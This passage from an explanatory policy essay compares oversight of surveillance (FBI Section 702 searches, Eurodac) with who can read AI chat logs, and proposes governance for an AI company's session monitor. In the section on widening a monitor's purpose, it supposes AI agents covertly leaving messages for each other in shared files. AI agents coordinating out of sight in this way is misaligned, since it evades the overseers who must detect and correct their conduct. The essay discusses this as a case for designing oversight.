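These are counts of distinct search terms. ODNI explains that fifteen searches for the same email address count as one, but a person with several addresses and phone numbers can be counted several times. When the FBI runs a batch of 50 terms and only one concerns an American, it counts all 50. Much of the 2021 total came from batch searches for a huge number of possible victims of foreign hackers.

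The rules have long allowed a search only if specific facts make it reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, describes how the FBI broke them. From about 2016, the department's lawyers found more and more improper searches, many by staff who had misunderstood the standard. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, ruled that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Constitution. The FBI began requiring written justifications in 2019, but the lawyers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021.

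Agents had searched for information about people involved in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, people involved in the George Floyd protests, and a member of the House Intelligence Committee. One batch of searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that only eight of the search terms met the standard.

One effective reform changed a default setting. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by supporters of a warrant requirement, explains that FBI systems used to include Section 702 data in a search unless the agent opted out. After the FBI made agents opt in, the number of searches, counted by the older method that included repeats, fell from as many as 3.4 million to about 200,000. Part of that drop came from the end of large batches of searches related to hacking. An AI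 company could likewise leave agent sessions out of its general search tool unless the person searching chooses to include them.

In April 2024 Congress went further by requiring agents to get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search for an American, and requiring the Justice Department to audit each recorded search within 180 days. The law also bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The inspector general found that widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped, and that most remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The review covered only one year under the new law, so the inspector general drew no conclusion about whether the improvement would last.

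Some searches had escaped the new controls. In August 2024 the department's lawyers learned of a filter that let agents choose from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI had not classed this as searching, so the usual approvals and audits did not happen. Just Security reports that the filter stayed in use until early 2025 and that the lawyers had no historical data to check how agents had used it. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants tighter limits, calls the violations systemic. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, reports a 94% drop in searches between 2022 and 2025, but the true figure is unknown because the FBI did not count searches made with the filter.

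In March 2026, the surveillance court renewed the programme but objected to filtering tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages, The American Prospect (2026) reported, citing The New York Times. An AI company could make the same mistake if it logged searches by name but not the use of dashboards and filters that lead to the same conversations.

Strict controls can also discourage legitimate work. Several officials told the inspector general they were worried that agents were skipping searches they should run and might miss threats. This evidence is anecdotal, and the reforms were partly meant to reduce searches after years of abuse. Just Security argues that a warrant requirement would ease the problem, because an agent with a weak case would risk only a judge's refusal, not disciplinary action. The requirement might also be less of a burden than the number of searches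 suggests, since The Record reports that only about 28% of the 2025 searches returned anything. If agents needed a warrant only when a search returned something, the recorded searches would have required roughly 2,100 applications.

The FBI also receives only data about targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, who made up about 3% of all Section 702 targets in 2025. Agents therefore cannot search the data collected on other targets, even if they break the search rules.

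Section 702 expired in June 2026, after the House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Collection continues because the court approves it a year at a time, and the law lets an existing approval run its course (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law this year, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Supporters of renewal hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

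The programme has had lawyers who could read the searches, a court that could refuse approval, and published totals. The inspector general credits oversight with bringing the violations to light, but it worked slowly, and agents improperly searched for many people in the meantime.

### Eurodac

The EU opened Eurodac in January 2003 to show whether an asylum seeker had already applied in another member state or entered the EU through one. It stores the fingerprints of applicants aged 14 and over for up to ten years. The founding regulation limited the database's use to deciding which country should handle a claim.

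The European Commission proposed giving police access to the database in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 and revived it in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that nobody had shown the access was necessary. Lawmakers adopted the proposal anyway in June 2013, and police could search the database from 20 July 2015.

The new regulation let police search only in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, and only after they had tried other fingerprint databases and a separate authority had confirmed that they met the conditions. But it also applied to data that the EU had collected under the old rules. The earlier law had blocked the records of people who received refugee status, and the new one unblocked them and let police search them for three years after the person was granted protection.

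A further regulation, which applies from 12 June 2026, adds facial images, lowers the minimum age to six, and expands the database's use in controlling irregular migration.

Eurodac failed differently from TraceTogether, because its limit was already in a statute and lawmakers openly rewrote it. By Koops's definition this is hardly function creep, because the EU debated the change for years. An asylum seeker whose fingerprints became searchable may still see little difference, because they had no vote on the change and no real option to refuse fingerprinting.

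No access control can stop a legislature from changing the rules, but a short retention period at least limits how much old data a new law can reach.

### Who can read the chats, and who checks?

AI companies disclose some of their rules on who can read user conversations, and these rules vary with the reason for reading. Safety reviewers at OpenAI can open flagged conversations, and a small approved group at Anthropic can open retained ones. Reviewing chats to judge the quality of the answers can involve many more readers.

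In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) summarises what each company says about this kind of review.

| Company | Whose chats people may read to check quality | Stated protection |
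|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users' | Contractors see no usernames, and a filter model removes personal information |
| Anthropic | Users who have switched the setting on | The company removes account identifiers first |
| Google | Some Gemini users', from saved chats | A notice in Gemini tells users that people review some chats |

OpenAI's contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows how the person has used the chatbot before and where they may live. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers. Someone's job, town and illness could together identify them without a name. There is no evidence that a contractor has identified or profiled anyone, and rating answers is not safety monitoring. But a user who has read only about OpenAI's safety reviewers would underestimate how many people might see a conversation.

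404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. That may not be enough under EU law, which requires organisations to tell people who will receive their data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient could work out whose it is. The case involved an EU agency that had given a consultancy comments labelled with codes instead of names. It concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR contains a matching duty.

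Outsiders' ways of checking this are limited and uneven. European regulators can demand records and inspect companies. In Canada, the AI Safety Institute has seen OpenAI's protocols, but British Columbia's privacy commissioner is still in court over documents. OpenAI and Anthropic also commission security audits of their business products and share the reports with customers. These audits can test whether access controls work as described, but they don't usually cover whether a reviewer had a good reason to open a particular chat.

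The FBI, which works largely in secret, publishes a yearly count of its searches for information about Americans. AI companies publish no comparable count of how often their staff or contractors open users' conversations, or for which purposes. OpenAI already publishes the number of requests it gets from the authorities, so it could add the number of conversations its own people read. Even if that count were correct, an outside auditor would need to examine a sample of the cases, because a total doesn't show whether an employee was conducting a careful investigation or looking up an ex-partner.

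### Widening a purpose openly

A monitor whose purpose could never change would become less useful as new dangers appeared. Suppose a company has told staff that its monitor checks each session for agents that exceed their instructions. The safety team then suspects that agents working for different employees are leaving messages for each other in shared files. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare sessions across employees, and the comparison would also show who works with whom. The company has a good reason to widen the monitor's purpose, but employees could reasonably want limits on the expanded monitoring.

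Court review of surveillance under Section 702 is a useful example of an outside check. In April 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to the kinds of foreign intelligence that agencies may collect under the programme, but they still needed the surveillance court's approval. According to ODNI, the court refused on 20 February 2025 because the procedures of the NSA and the CIA did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the procedures to make the rule clearer, and the court approved the new version on 9 April. The government published both decisions in August.

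An AI company could follow a similar procedure on a smaller scale. The safety team would write down the new danger, why the existing purpose doesn't cover it and what the monitor would do differently. A new assessment would estimate how many people the change would affect and how often the monitor would flag them wrongly, ideally from a small trial. Somebody outside the team, such as a works council or an independent board, would be able to reject the change. The company would then tell people about the new monitoring before it started, including who would receive the alerts. It could name the danger without revealing how the monitor detects it, since a full description might help an attacker.

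The new purpose should normally cover only sessions recorded after the notice. When old sessions are the only way to learn how long a problem has existed, the company could permit a search of them that reports on agents' behaviour but withholds employees' names, unless a specific incident justified revealing one.

In an emergency, the company might allow the wider monitoring for 30 days before completing the full assessment, but bar any use of the results in personnel decisions. The permission would end if the trial found no coordinating agents; otherwise, the team could use the findings as evidence when asking for more time.

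Expiry dates help only if something stops when they arrive. Congress has had to reconsider Section 702 repeatedly because the law expires, but the latest expiry left collection running for another nine months. This avoids a sudden gap in intelligence but also removes much of the pressure on lawmakers to settle the dispute. For a monitor, the company could put the end date in the signed instruction, so the software stops comparing employees' sessions on that day unless the approver signs again.
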